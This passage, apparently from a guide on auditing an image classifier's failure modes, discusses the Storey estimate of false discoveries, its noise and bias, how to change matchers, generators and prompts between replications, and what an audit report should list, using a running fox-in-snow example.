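|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 80% | 8 | 32% | 17% |
| 50% | 21 | 57% | 24% |

At 50% power, most of the failed replications are of real findings, so the 57% is far higher than the loop's actual error rate. The Storey estimate also rises, because a few real failures now have p-values above 0.5, but it rises much less.

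The Storey estimate can be too high when findings are wrong because the opposite of what they claim is true. In experiments by Madras and colleagues, one method produced the claim that an image generator completed certain complex patterns correctly less than 90% of the time. On fresh examples, the generator succeeded in 99 of 100, giving a p-value of 1.00. Nearly all p-values for such claims are above 0.5, and the estimator counts each one twice. In the task about right-handed people, 49% of the findings from this method failed at 0.05, but the Storey estimate was 72%. For an agent that kept a log of its text queries, 38% failed at 0.05 and the Storey estimate was lower, at 27%.

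The estimate is also noisy. With exactly 8 false findings, the number of p-values above 0.5 will usually be between 2 and 6, so the estimate can easily range from 8% to 24%. For the fox group's five findings, each p-value above 0.5 would add 40 percentage points. One audit with so few findings can't produce a useful estimate, so the group would have to combine results from many audits.

A higher cut-off lets in fewer real failures but makes the estimate noisier, because at 0.9 each p-value above the cut-off counts as ten false findings. *Adaptive Storey's null proportion estimator* (2023) gives an example in which the estimate first falls and then rises above 100% as the cut-off increases, so the group should fix the cut-off before it sees the p-values. It should also use separate photos for each replication to limit dependence between the p-values. In the simulations of *Estimation of Proportion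 of Null Hypotheses Under Dependence* (2024), stronger dependence moved the estimate towards 100%, whatever the true share.

### Changing the parts that could be wrong

New examples protect against chance differences, but not against a fault that affects every example in the same way. If the matcher again accepts overexposed photos as snow, the false 11-point difference will appear again in the new photos with a small p-value. The Storey estimator will then count it as a real finding.

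Madras and colleagues used the same language model to discover findings and to check them. They warn that a finding may not hold for prompts generated in a different way. Their low estimated FDRs therefore show that the findings recur under very similar conditions, but not that they hold in general.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), citing Johnson and colleagues, notes that slice-finding algorithms can return unrepresentative images. Repeating the search with the same algorithm could return similar ones.

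The group should keep the classifier, the wording, the population, the comparison set, the direction and the test the same, since changing any of these would change the hypothesis being tested. It should change the parts that supply and judge the examples.

| Part | Mistake that would recur | What to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher | Accepts overexposed photos as snow | People who can't see the classifier's answers |
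| Generator | Smears the fox's legs into the snow | Real camera photos, or a second generator if there are none |
| Prompts | Put nearly every fox at the same distance | New scene descriptions written by a different model |
| Source of class labels | Misses foxes in snow | People who can't see the classifier's answers |

If the group can run two replications, it should first repeat the test with the original set-up and then with the new one. If the difference disappears in the first replication, it was probably due to chance, provided the test had enough power. If it appears in the first but not the second, the cause is probably one of the parts that changed, and the group can switch them back one at a time to find out which. If the group can run only one replication, it should use the new set-up, because a finding that replicates there has been tested against both chance and the most likely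 systematic mistakes.

### What the audit report should contain

A reader who sees only a list of five confirmed failures can't judge how reliable they are, because the list could come from a careful test of 20 hypotheses or from the luckiest results among 500. The table shows what the group should report, with some examples from the snow hypothesis. The matching and follow-up figures did not appear earlier in that example.

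| Item | The fox group's entry |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses tested | The proposer wrote 60. After merging duplicates and screening, the group tested 20, and the appendix lists all 20 with their p-values. |
| Data the proposer saw | Captions and errors from the discovery set. It saw no confirmation photos or results. |
| Matcher accuracy | People found snow in 96% of a sample of accepted photos and in 1% of the comparison photos. The figures were similar for photos the classifier got right and wrong. |
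| Correction | BH at 10% on all 20 p-values. |
| Error-rate difference | 16% on 200 new snow photos and 10% on 800 new photos without snow, a difference of 6 points (95% interval 0.5 to 11.5). |
| Smallest detectable difference | About 15 points for conditions with 100 photos, with 80% power if only one failure is real. |

The group measures the difference on photos taken after the test because selection probably inflated the original 9 points. If the group has no such photos yet, it should report the original figure and state that it comes from the data used for selection.

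The smallest detectable difference matters most for the 15 hypotheses that the group did not confirm. The group should report it separately for conditions with fewer photos. With 20 photos of a condition and 400 for comparison, it would be about 30 points, so the classifier could be wrong on a third of those 20 photos and the audit would probably miss the problem.
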